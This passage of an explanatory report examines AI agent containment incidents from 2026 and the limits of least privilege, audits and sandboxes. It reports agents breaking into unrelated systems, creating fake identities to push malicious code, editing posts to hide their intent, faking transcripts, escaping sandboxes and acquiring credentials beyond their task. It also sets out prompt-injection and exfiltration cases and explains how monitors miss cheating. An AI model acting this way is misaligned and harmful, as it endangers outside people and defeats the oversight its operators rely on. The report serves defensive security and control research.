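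The research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped the attack without being asked.

The newest model behaved best, which fits the idea that more advanced models handle such situations better. Anthropic rightly warns against concluding much from this result. The two newer models had one run each, and the scenarios gave them different evidence. A company with the expected name is easier to mistake for part of an exercise than an unrelated cloud account is. The research model also stopped only after it had broken in.

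Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. That is a fair description of how the models got online, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it recognised that a system was real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

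The harm stayed limited partly by luck. The registry's own security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, and the research model stopped by itself. The earliest incidents took place in April, but Anthropic did not discover them until late July. By the time it published, it had contacted two of the affected companies, and neither had noticed anything.

### AISI's internet access for downloading tools

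*Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs in which seven models worked on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

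The agents had internet access for downloading, but no technical rule limited them to that. AISI also had not told them not to use the internet for other purposes or deceive people. AISI explains that models trained to behave well had not clearly needed such instructions.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, and planted text intended to make other AI tools run its code.

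Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with other models. These rates are not independent results, because most of the actions were part of the same sustained activity. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. As at OpenAI, separate runs could communicate because they could all read and write in the same place, in this case a public website.

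AISI is not certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits, which may have encouraged it to look outside them. But some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain the behavior.

The agents did all this without escaping the sandbox. They had permission to use the internet, and AISI found no attempt to break out or to attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other infrastructure but did not protect anyone outside AISI.

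People outside the test environments prevented much of the potential harm. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects, and it admits that several cases came close to causing harm.

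### Different failures, different repairs

The incidents involved four distinct failures, and a repair for one would often have done nothing for another.

| Failure | Example | Escape? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used a permission for another purpose | OpenAI's first message board | No | Keep each run's activity in the store separate |
| The operator's declaration was false | Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access | No | Test the connection before the exercise |
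| The operator relied on a purpose that nothing enforced | AISI's internet access for downloading tools | No | Limit the connection to approved downloads |
| Agents defeated working controls | OpenAI's breach in July | Yes | Fix the flaws and add independent controls |

In both the OpenAI message board case and the AISI internet access case, agents put access they had been granted to an unintended use. The cases differ in what the operator could have known. OpenAI had granted access that looked narrow, and a reviewer might have approved it without seeing that it let agents write to each other. AISI knew that an open connection allowed far more than downloads. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, as it acknowledges, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

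AISI now plans fine-grained network controls for its cyber ranges. A site like GitHub lets people download software, open accounts and write to each other, so a rule that allows the whole site would allow most of what the agents did there. It would be safer to copy the necessary tools to an internal server and block everything else.

OpenAI's package store was an arrangement of this kind. It made the internet harder to reach, because agents had to exploit a flaw to do what AISI's agents could do with an ordinary connection. But the store was a complicated program that every agent could connect to, and OpenAI relied on it to contain agents that were good at finding flaws in such programs. An operator who replaces internet access with an internal service therefore has to secure that service too, and block the service's own access to the outside wherever possible. OpenAI eventually removed the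 store from the environment.

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its sandboxes and changed its networks so that breaking into a single component would not be enough to reach the internet. It had also started requiring staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In June, the on-call staff had let the evaluation continue after an alert.

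On 20 September, 33 days after that announcement, another agent reached the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a training task in which the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and got through to a public chatbot.

OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other work in which those models used tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out further test attacks on its defences.

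This was probably an escape in the strict sense, because the agent got around a filter that OpenAI had in force, but it was less clear than the one in July. If the filter had never covered the route the agent took, the case also resembles Anthropic's open connection, although OpenAI's agent had to find a route that the filter missed, while Anthropic's models met no barrier.

OpenAI had relied on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It acknowledged that this safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Anthropic's prompt contained the same assumption, but OpenAI had made it in a document for its own staff. A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues.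 The paper describes full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal that OpenAI has not yet reached.

### Offline training and a faster stop

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving the training and evaluation of its frontier models to offline environments. The company also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries before training resumed. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks, the same three problems OpenAI had faced in July. The results suggest that the first version of a new boundary will usually have gaps.

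OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxed environments as the first part of a plan that runs from research to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops, which is similar to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

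The attack on Hugging Face lasted for days, so a stop within 35 seconds could have prevented most of it. But a faster stop would not have helped in June, when staff knew about the message board and decided to let the run continue. Making the stop automatic matters more than making it fast, because then nobody has to decide whether to end the run.

OpenAI can automate the decision because agents in its frontier training no longer have a legitimate reason to connect to the live internet, so every connection is a violation. A fairly simple program can detect a connection without working out what the agent was trying to do. AISI could not have used the same rule while its agents were downloading tools, because the program would have had to distinguish a download from an attempt to deceive a maintainer.

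However, agents working offline from a stored copy of the web will lack some of the pages their tasks require, and the trouble at OpenAI began in May with agents that could not reach the files they needed.

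## Auditing what agents have discovered

OpenAI can treat any internet connection from its offline training environment as a violation. Most companies can't use such a simple rule, because their agents need networks, files and customer records to work. These companies have to find out what their agents have discovered and decide which discoveries matter.

An affordance audit is a record of the operations and effects that an agent has found or used, compared with what its designers declared and what its task needed. A review of permissions is different, because it lists what the system allows. For the ticket agent, it would list the same twelve subcommands whatever the agent did. After a day's work, an audit of that agent might contain these entries:

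| Operation or effect | Declared | Needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| `show` and `reply` | Yes | Yes | The agent used both |
| `search` | No | No, but it helped | The agent found it in the help text and used it |
| `merge` | No | No | The agent used it to clear a request after the server refused `close` |
| `delete` | No | No | The agent read about it and left it alone |
| Copies of a reply sent to a customer's colleagues | No | No | The ticket system sent them automatically |

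The last entry is an effect the agent caused through another program. The agent had permission to reply, and its authority included the copies.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. An affordance audit can use all three. Before deployment, auditors examine interfaces, code and settings. During a run, they record the agent's calls, the processes those calls start and the network traffic. Afterwards, they search the transcripts, which contain the agent's calls, the results and often the model's written reasoning.

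### Rebuilding the tool list

The list of declared tools may be wrong or out of date. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rebuild the list from the agent's code and check it by running the agent.

1. A program starts at the agent's main script, follows the files and settings it refers to, and lists everything that looks like a tool.
2. For each candidate, a language model writes a request that should make the agent use that tool. The agent runs in a controlled environment, and a program checks the execution record to see whether the tool ran.
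3. A model writes a new description of each tool based on the inputs and outputs in the record.
4. A model suggests tools that the code search may have missed, and the system tests them in the same way.
5. The system labels each tool high-risk if it makes lasting changes and low-risk if it only reads.

The researchers tested this on 500 agents built from a pool of 20 tools. The method found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. It also made no errors on six agents from outside the study. These results depended on running the agent. When a model judged the candidates instead, the method missed many more tools and listed some that didn't exist.

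Rewriting tool descriptions also protects against some malicious ones. In tests of shadowing, where one tool's description changes how an agent uses another, rewriting reduced the attack's success rate to zero because the tool's author no longer controlled the text that the model read.

But a complete list of tools doesn't show all the effects those tools can have. A shell counts as one tool, so the method could find it every time without revealing what the agent can do with it. The descriptions also cover only the behaviour that the test requests triggered. A tool that acts differently on a certain date, or one whose server changes it the following week, could still pass.

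### Actions that the task does not need

Someone also has to establish what each task needs. Wu and colleagues built SkillScope to do this for skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that agents load. They call an action over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it, or if the agent could complete the task without it. They apply this definition only to sensitive actions, such as reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes.

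One real skill, "deep-work", records periods of concentrated work and charts them. A user might ask for a chart of the last seven days. The skill also includes instructions for the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect network settings and the history of commands typed on the computer. Sending the report would be legitimate if the user had asked for it, so a simple list of forbidden actions would not be enough to judge the skill.

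SkillScope first turns a skill's instructions and code into a graph of actions and marks those that seem to go beyond the skill's stated purpose. It then writes user requests that should lead to each marked action. For each request, it runs the skill twice, once as published and once with the action removed. A model compares the two runs and judges whether the second still did what the user asked. It separately judges whether the request authorised the action.

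Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope on 200 hand-labelled skills. It identified 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the 100 harmless ones. When a model judged necessity without seeing the paired runs, the system caught 82 and wrongly flagged 25. As with AgenTRIM, running the software gave much better evidence than having a model read it.

SkillScope confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590, or nearly 10%, of the 68,312 usable skills that Wu and colleagues had collected from public marketplaces. In about 77% of these, the problem was only in the written instructions, so a conventional code scan would not have found it. An overly broad instruction has the same effect as a malicious one, so many of the developers may have meant no harm.

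The necessity test is strict. If the ticket agent ran a command to look up a colleague's earlier fix, the test could flag that command because the agent could have answered without it, even though a company might prefer the better answer that the lookup made possible. An auditor should therefore review an action flagged as unnecessary before deciding whether to forbid it.

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an over-privileged action runs only when the user's request calls for it. This reduced the number of such actions in the labelled set from 472 to 54, counting each action once per task in which it occurred. Some remained because the agent overlooked the new restriction among the surrounding text. The rewritten instruction is still a convention in Norman's sense, so a company that needs certainty also has to restrict the agent's permissions.

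### Auditing the harness

An accurate list of tools and tasks has limited use if the harness doesn't enforce the rules. For example, the harness might check a permission only after the action has happened, or let a tool open a file outside its folder.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such flaws in OpenClaw's source code in June 2026. They used Semgrep and CodeQL, two existing programs that search code for risky patterns without running it. They wrote new rules for both, based on 229 flaws that OpenClaw had disclosed before April, and tested the rules on 217 flaws disclosed later.

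| Program | Later flaws found with standard rules | With the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The standard rules did badly because they were written mainly for websites, which rarely load skills or build prompts. The improvement is large, but the scoring was generous, since Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as found if the program flagged anything in a file that the eventual repair changed.

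On the current version of OpenClaw, the two programs produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The researchers checked 25 from each and found three real problems in each sample, or 12%. They spread the samples across the rules. The rules that produced the most warnings yielded no real problems in the samples, so the share among all the warnings may be lower than 12%.

The rules also worked poorly where security depends on what someone intended. They detected 13 of 15 flaws that let a program follow a link out of its permitted folder, but only 37.5% of incomplete blocklists with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. An incomplete blocklist looks like any other, so only someone who knows what it should contain can see the gap. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same problem with forgotten prohibitions.

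### Records made during a run

Audits before deployment cannot cover everything an agent will try, so operators also need records of what it does. Surapani and colleagues treat each tool call as the unit to authorise and audit. They include in their description of a call the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the scope, the time or session, and evidence of where the content that prompted it came from. With this record, a company could tell whether the ticket agent merged two requests because Ana asked or because a customer's message suggested it.

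A call record is enough to audit a narrow tool but not a shell. Suppose an agent asks the shell to run a project's tests, and one test uploads a file. The call record shows only the request to run the tests. A record of processes would show which program uploaded the file, and a record of network traffic would show where the data went.

These records also have to be kept where the agent can't alter them. In the July incident, some of OpenAI's agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. A network record kept on a separate machine could have exposed the mismatch if the hidden command had contacted another system.

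Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI now examines its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions much more closely. Anthropic concluded that monitoring its evaluation logs in real time would have helped it find its own problem sooner. It also named a simpler measure, checking every possible route to the internet before the evaluations began. A short script that tries to connect from inside the environment could do part of this check without anyone having to judge what an agent meant.

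### Searching transcripts afterwards

Anthropic's review of past evaluations was effectively an affordance audit. The designers had declared that the models had no internet access, and the reviewers looked for runs in which a model had found some. They covered 141,006 runs in which a connection could have been possible. The review began on 23 July 2026, and by the next day Anthropic had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs. Nobody could read that many transcripts in two days, so software must have done most of the sorting.

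OpenAI's search of the written reasoning from training was instead meant to measure how the rate of probing changed over a training run. A screen that makes mistakes can still be useful for this, even if it might be almost useless for finding individual cases. If it wrongly flags the same small share of runs throughout training, the errors raise the measured rate throughout but do not create an upward trend.

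### False alarms

Individual cases are hard to find because they are rare. Suppose a screen catches all six affected runs in Anthropic's review and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 141,000. A reviewer would then have 147 transcripts to check, including 141 false alarms, and only about one in 25 would be a real case. At an hour each, this would take one person nearly four working weeks. If the screen wrongly flagged 1%, there would be 1,410 false alarms, and only one in 236 flagged runs would be a real case. For at least half the flagged runs to be real cases, the screen could wrongly flag no more than one in 23,500 harmless runs.

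(These error rates are illustrative. Anthropic did not publish the real ones.)

A stricter screen saves work but may miss an incident. Two of Anthropic's three incidents involved only one run each. If a screen misses 10% of affected runs at random, the probability that it misses at least one of those two incidents is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The third incident involved four runs, so the screen would almost certainly catch at least one of them.

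Error rates measured on a test set may also be misleading. SkillScope wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless skills in its labelled set. At that rate, the scan of the marketplaces would have produced about 3,700 false alarms. But when people checked a sample of 300 skills it had flagged, they confirmed about 94%, which implies fewer than 400 false alarms across the whole scan. The harmless skills in the labelled set were presumably harder to judge than most. The rules for OpenClaw, by contrast, performed well on known flaws but produced mostly false alarms on current code. An auditor therefore needs to check a sample of the actual alarms, whatever the test results.

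An auditor needs some known cases to estimate how many a screen misses. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a language model to search transcripts for cheating and compared the results with examples people had found by hand. It still describes its figures as lower bounds. Anthropic's count of three incidents should also be read as a lower bound.

A firm limit, such as OpenAI's ban on outside connections, avoids much of this difficulty because a single violation in the network record is enough to start an investigation.

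### Missing and false records

Transcripts can be incomplete or false. METR put the share of transcripts with faked tool calls at about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because METR's automated search missed several fakes that the researchers knew about, and more careful fakes would have been harder to detect.

Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because a container had reset. To measure the gap, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It estimated that the transcripts included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same method wherever two systems record the same events, such as a harness and the service it calls.

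The agents that tried to alter their transcripts were mostly unconcerned about their written reasoning, and often explained there what they were doing. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on such reasoning. The reasoning was a useful check on the record of actions, but auditors cannot count on having it. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. Asking models afterwards was also unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

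OpenAI's measurements of probing in training have the same weakness. If a model writes down less of its reasoning as training continues, the measured rate could fall while the model probes just as often.

Auditors who use agents to read the transcripts have to check those agents too. One of METR's agents summarised an attempt to add malicious code to a private repository, but didn't make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. Over six days, METR's researchers used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, and their agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Few companies could afford this for every incident.

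The agents that Engländer and colleagues studied saw complete solutions and mostly ignored them, so an audit of only the operations they used would have missed the unused solutions. Recording what an agent reads as well as what it does would help. But even a perfect transcript can't show a capability that the agent never came across, and a newer model may find that capability in the same environment. To find such capabilities, auditors need to analyze who can reach what. This is feasible for many particular systems, although no program can do it for all of them.

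### Deciding what to do about a discovery

When an audit finds a capability the agent doesn't need, the simplest response is to remove it. Ana's agent has no reason to delete requests, so the company should remove that permission from the agent's credential. Hiding `delete` from the help text would not be enough. After the change, someone should try the deletion again through every tool the agent has, including the shell.

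Sometimes the company can remove an unwanted effect of an operation and keep the operation itself. For example, support staff may need `merge` to combine duplicate requests, but the ticket system could require the same approval for merging a request into a closed one as for closing the request directly.

When an agent discovers a useful capability, the company should declare it and define its scope. For example, the company might allow `search` but limit it to requests about the same product. Reviewers would then know that the agent can read more than one request, and could consider this before connecting another tool. If the company leaves `search` undeclared because it has caused no trouble, the next review will start from an incomplete list of the agent's capabilities.

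The remaining choice is to accept the affordance and monitor it. This is reasonable when removing it would prevent the agent from doing its job and the possible harm is small, as with the copies of replies that go to a customer's colleagues. However, monitoring is hard to keep up. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July that it existed or how significant it was.

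An accepted affordance therefore needs a named person to watch it, a limit that triggers a stop, and a date on which the acceptance ends unless someone renews it. The audit should also record why the company accepted the affordance. AISI based its decision to allow open internet access on how earlier models behaved, and writing that reason down would have made it easier to notice when it no longer applied.

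### Having agents test the environment first

A company can learn about many affordances before the real work starts by having agents look for them. AgenTRIM already runs an agent to confirm its tools. A broader test would give an agent the same harness and tools as the working agents and ask it to find anything it can do that is not on the declared list. It would read the same help texts and error messages, and could try far more combinations than a human reviewer. In October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new training environment, and they found several ways out before training resumed.

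The credentials used in such a test should work only on copies of the company's data, because an agent that discovers `delete` may try it. The environment needs stronger isolation than usual, since the agent's job is to find gaps. Auditors should reproduce each reported discovery, because the agent may misunderstand what it found or report something it did not do. After the test, they should remove everything the agent left behind, such as the kind of key material that later agents reused at OpenAI.

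A test that finds no escapes can't rule out a low escape rate. If 1,000 independent runs produce no escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per run, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that then launched 50,000 similar runs would see about 150 escapes on average. If the agents can share what they find, a single discovery may affect all of them.

The calculation also assumes that the test agents resemble the working ones. Agents that have a day for a task may find capabilities that agents in a one-hour test did not, and an agent looking for gaps behaves differently from one that is stuck on a spreadsheet task. Companies should therefore include some ordinary tasks in the test and make a few of them impossible, because broken tasks led to so much of the probing at OpenAI. They should repeat the test whenever they change the model, add a tool or let agents run for longer.

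## Does runtime discovery defeat least privilege?

Tests and audits show operators some of what their agents can do, but never everything. This could mean that least privilege is out of reach for agents. The argument goes like this:

1. To grant the least privilege a task needs, a designer has to know what effects each permission confers.
2. When an agent has open-ended tools, nobody has a list of those effects in advance.
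3. A capable, persistent agent will find some of the unlisted effects.
4. So permissions chosen from declarations will often exceed what the task needs, without the designer knowing.

Excess permissions exist whether or not an agent finds them, as with PocketOS's token. Making agents less inclined to explore would therefore make these permissions less dangerous without reducing them.

### Whether the designer needs a full list

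A designer who allows only a few chosen effects does not need to list all the effects to block. A test of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and fixes problems in cloud services, shows why this can be useful. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the screenshot there. The screenshot was only a test image, but it could have contained a customer's data.

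Few people would have thought to put that effect on a list. Microsoft now blocks all outgoing connections by default, at a boundary the agent cannot change, which stops the upload even if no engineer has heard of the service.

Blocking by default does not protect against misuse of what the designer allows. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that could contact only approved internet addresses. These included Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

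Anthropic had thought of its list as a set of permitted destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function available at that address. It fixed the problem by allowing only requests that carried the session's own token.

The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. The designer needs to know what the allowed connections and operations can do, which is much less than everything an agent might attempt. Checks placed closer to where an operation takes effect further reduce what the designer needs to know. If a credential allows only `show` on one ticket, the designer needs to understand that operation and can ignore the other eleven.

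### Whether narrow tools solve the problem

The second premise applies only to open-ended tools, and designers don't have to provide them. The ticket agent could work with two narrow tools whose direct effects can be listed on half a page.

Even an agent that seems to need an open-ended tool can sometimes be limited to a list of permitted actions. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, which can be combined in endless ways, and a rule about individual clicks would be meaningless. But its actions on a website also pass through web requests, which have recognisable meanings, such as posting a comment. A site accepts only a limited number of kinds of request, so they can be listed. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that checks these requests using information from the website's developers.

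However, narrow tools and strict rules make agents somewhat less useful. CaMeL, a well-known design, turns the user's request into a program and tracks where each piece of data comes from. By default, it refuses any tool call whose arguments derive from untrusted data, even indirectly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports that agents under this strict policy completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Agents also fail some tasks without such a defence, so the policy did not cause all the failures. But the paper attributes many of them to treating all untrusted data as equally risky, and proposes looser rules for low-risk actions such as listing calendar events. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the design relies on tools with clear meanings, and that agents that operate a browser, computer or phone often lack such tools.

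People also make mistakes when writing the lists. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but allowed an ordinary network test without it. Christodorescu and colleagues report that an attacker could use that test to leak secrets. Microsoft recently found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still available through another route.

The objection largely succeeds for agents that can do their work with narrow tools. It is much weaker for a coding agent, because running code that nobody has seen before is part of the job. The designer can partly choose whether the second premise holds, but shortening the list means the agent can no longer do some tasks.

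### Whether agents will go looking

Developers can make discovery less likely. OpenAI's production harness sometimes reduced out-of-bounds attacks more than a hundredfold. The agents that Engländer and colleagues tested often ignored complete solutions that were plainly visible. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code stops most overeager actions before they run and blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands.

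The third premise is only that agents will find some unlisted effects, so lower rates do not refute it. Anthropic also observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. It has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task. It has also seen them recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key.

Persistence also makes success more likely. In prompt injection tests against Claude Opus 4.7, single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5% to 6% of the time. The attacker made the repeated attempts in these tests, but an agent also gets repeated chances during a long run.

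Microsoft's experience is better evidence about ordinary work than OpenAI's incidents. In an early test, its agent was preparing a code change when its GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of its own harness, worked out how to request a new login, and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use. Nobody had attacked it or told it to look for gaps. This shows that an agent can discover a route to new permissions during ordinary work, but Microsoft doesn't say how often such things happened, so we can't tell whether this is usual.

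Some failures involve no discovery. Another run of the same agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because it remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe. Because shutting down the machine was the declared purpose of the task, a perfect list of effects would not have prevented this mistake.

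### What the argument establishes

The designer will eventually find some of the excess permissions through audits and test runs. But an audit covers a particular model and set of tools, both of which change.

The conclusion that runtime discovery defeats least privilege is well supported for agents with a shell or broad credentials, but much less so for agents with a few narrow tools. In both cases, it is a good argument only against choosing permissions by reading a tool's description and granting whatever the tool seems to need. A designer can instead start from the effects the task requires, block all others as close as possible to where they would occur, and adjust the limits when the agent gets stuck.

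Christodorescu and colleagues give many of the reasons why least privilege is hard for agents, but still expect it to be "a necessary component" of defending agents against prompt injection. They also point out where it stops helping. Suppose an agent needs a secret key to upload finished software to one server. An access rule can only grant or deny the key, so it cannot ensure that the agent uses the key only for that upload.

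An agent can have exactly the permissions it needs and still misuse them. Information-flow control is meant to prevent this by labelling data and tracking where it goes, but nobody yet knows how to tell which inputs influenced a language model's output. The system has to assume that all of them did, so every piece of data soon carries every label.

### Limiting the environment first

Engineers who still have to run agents disagree about what to do next. Anthropic and Microsoft both start with the agent's environment, then add other measures.

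Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows each time people give agents more access. Anthropic therefore wants to limit the damage through the agent's environment first, and then steer the model's behaviour.

Its best evidence is an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's defences in the model are designed to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, and they failed here because the instruction came from the user. A network block, or a sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, would have stopped the transfer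 regardless of who wrote the prompt.

Microsoft puts it more bluntly: "If the environment permits it, the agent will eventually do it." After the GitHub incident, Microsoft moved the agent's code and tools into a small virtual machine, separate from the harness that controls them. Programs in that machine now receive a placeholder instead of a credential. A proxy outside the machine exchanges the placeholder for a real credential, but only for one tool call, one destination and one operation. An agent that finds a placeholder in a file cannot reuse it, so this design deals directly with stray tokens like the one at PocketOS.

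Firm limits can also let agents work more independently. Anthropic's sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could not affect anything important.

Both companies are describing their own products, and Microsoft gives no figures for how often its new limits stop a harmful action or break a useful one. Both also report gaps. At Anthropic, the standard isolation software held, but the company's custom-built proxy failed. The virtual machine that contained Cowork also kept out customers' security software, so customers could not see what the agent was doing inside.

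### Applying ordinary security more strictly

Many security practitioners think the incidents of 2026 call for no new theory, because the companies had neglected precautions they already knew about. In a 2025 talk, for example, OpenAI's Fouad Matin recommended isolation, enforceable network limits and review of consequential actions, according to the summary in AI Engineer's *Safety and security for code-executing agents*. In *Sandbox security*, OpenAI also advises developers to allow outgoing traffic only to approved endpoints and to use separate environments for workloads that must not share data.

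The Stack reports a talk by another OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, who warned that models might try to gain full control of a system "in an overzealous fashion". He recommended small virtual machines over containers, which share more of the underlying system. According to The Stack, OpenAI strengthened the sandbox, but nobody paid enough attention to a vulnerable connection across its boundary.

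On this view, organisational repairs matter as much as technical ones. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Green also found it hard to tell who had the authority to secure training and evaluation runs. In August, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules about who could stop a run. Even a perfect permission system would not help much if nobody could overrule the researchers who want an exception.

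Green agrees with the security practitioners that containment has not been fairly tested, so the incidents cannot show whether the models or the infrastructure was the main problem. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, go further, saying that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But they don't think these methods will be enough as agents improve, and they want more research on controlling agents. They expect extra investment in control to achieve more than extra investment in alignment.

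Doing the basics well is hard. An engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, quoted by Green, describes thousands of researchers who keep changing thousands of training environments. Each change can make false an assumption that somebody relied on to secure the environment.

### Counting on the model's conduct too

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). Companies can strengthen their sandboxes, but agents will be much more capable in six months. If those agents have the same motives as the ones in July, they will search just as hard for holes in the sandboxes.

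Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, gives the theoretical version of this concern. He separates control over an AI's motives from control over its options, and thinks the central difficulty with restricting options is that advanced AIs might use strategies humans could not come up with. This strengthens the second premise, because it means nobody could write the full list even with unlimited time. Blocking by default helps because it also stops routes nobody has thought of, but only while the block holds, and an unfamiliar strategy might target the block itself.

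Green adds that a useful agent needs information, so its sandbox must have openings, and what passes through them has to be monitored. Agents produce far too much data for people to read, so another model has to monitor it, probably a cheaper and less capable one. The company then has to trust that model, which brings back the alignment problem the sandbox was supposed to avoid.

Relying on a model's conduct is difficult because nobody can guarantee it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. Cotra calls for minimum standards and for work on removing models' motivation to cheat, rather than relying on conduct alone.

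### Green's conclusion

Green presents himself as a neutral judge between the security and alignment camps, but his concern differs from both of theirs. He worries about agents that behave well and never leave their sandboxes, but follow orders from people who have no right to give them.

His evidence comes largely from OpenAI's account of its incident. One agent had judged attacking Hugging Face "clearly unethical", then changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI also found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. Green thinks the same weakness could let a malicious instruction spread from one personal agent to the next through email or shared documents. He expects this to affect even well-protected agents, such as Meta's Muse, which runs in a container and cannot see its user's credentials. Researchers have shown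 that models will pass on such instructions, but Green knows of no case outside a test.

Least privilege gives only partial protection against an instruction that spreads through messages. A personal agent has to read and send messages, and the instruction needs little else. Narrower permissions would limit what the instruction could do at each agent it reaches, but they would not help the agent identify whose instruction it was, which Hardy's compiler also could not do.

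### How much usefulness to give up

All these people want several kinds of protection. They disagree mainly about what to work on next, and more sharply about how much an agent should be allowed to do in the meantime.

Anthropic accepts a good deal of risk to make Claude more useful. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It argues that as agents become able to do more, more is lost by not using them. Microsoft is stricter for now. Its agent may read without approval, but a person has to approve every change, and deletions are blocked. Its engineers don't want to keep this arrangement because it leaves a person running the system one click at a time. They are building a separate guard that would check the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and let low-risk changes through without a person's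 approval.

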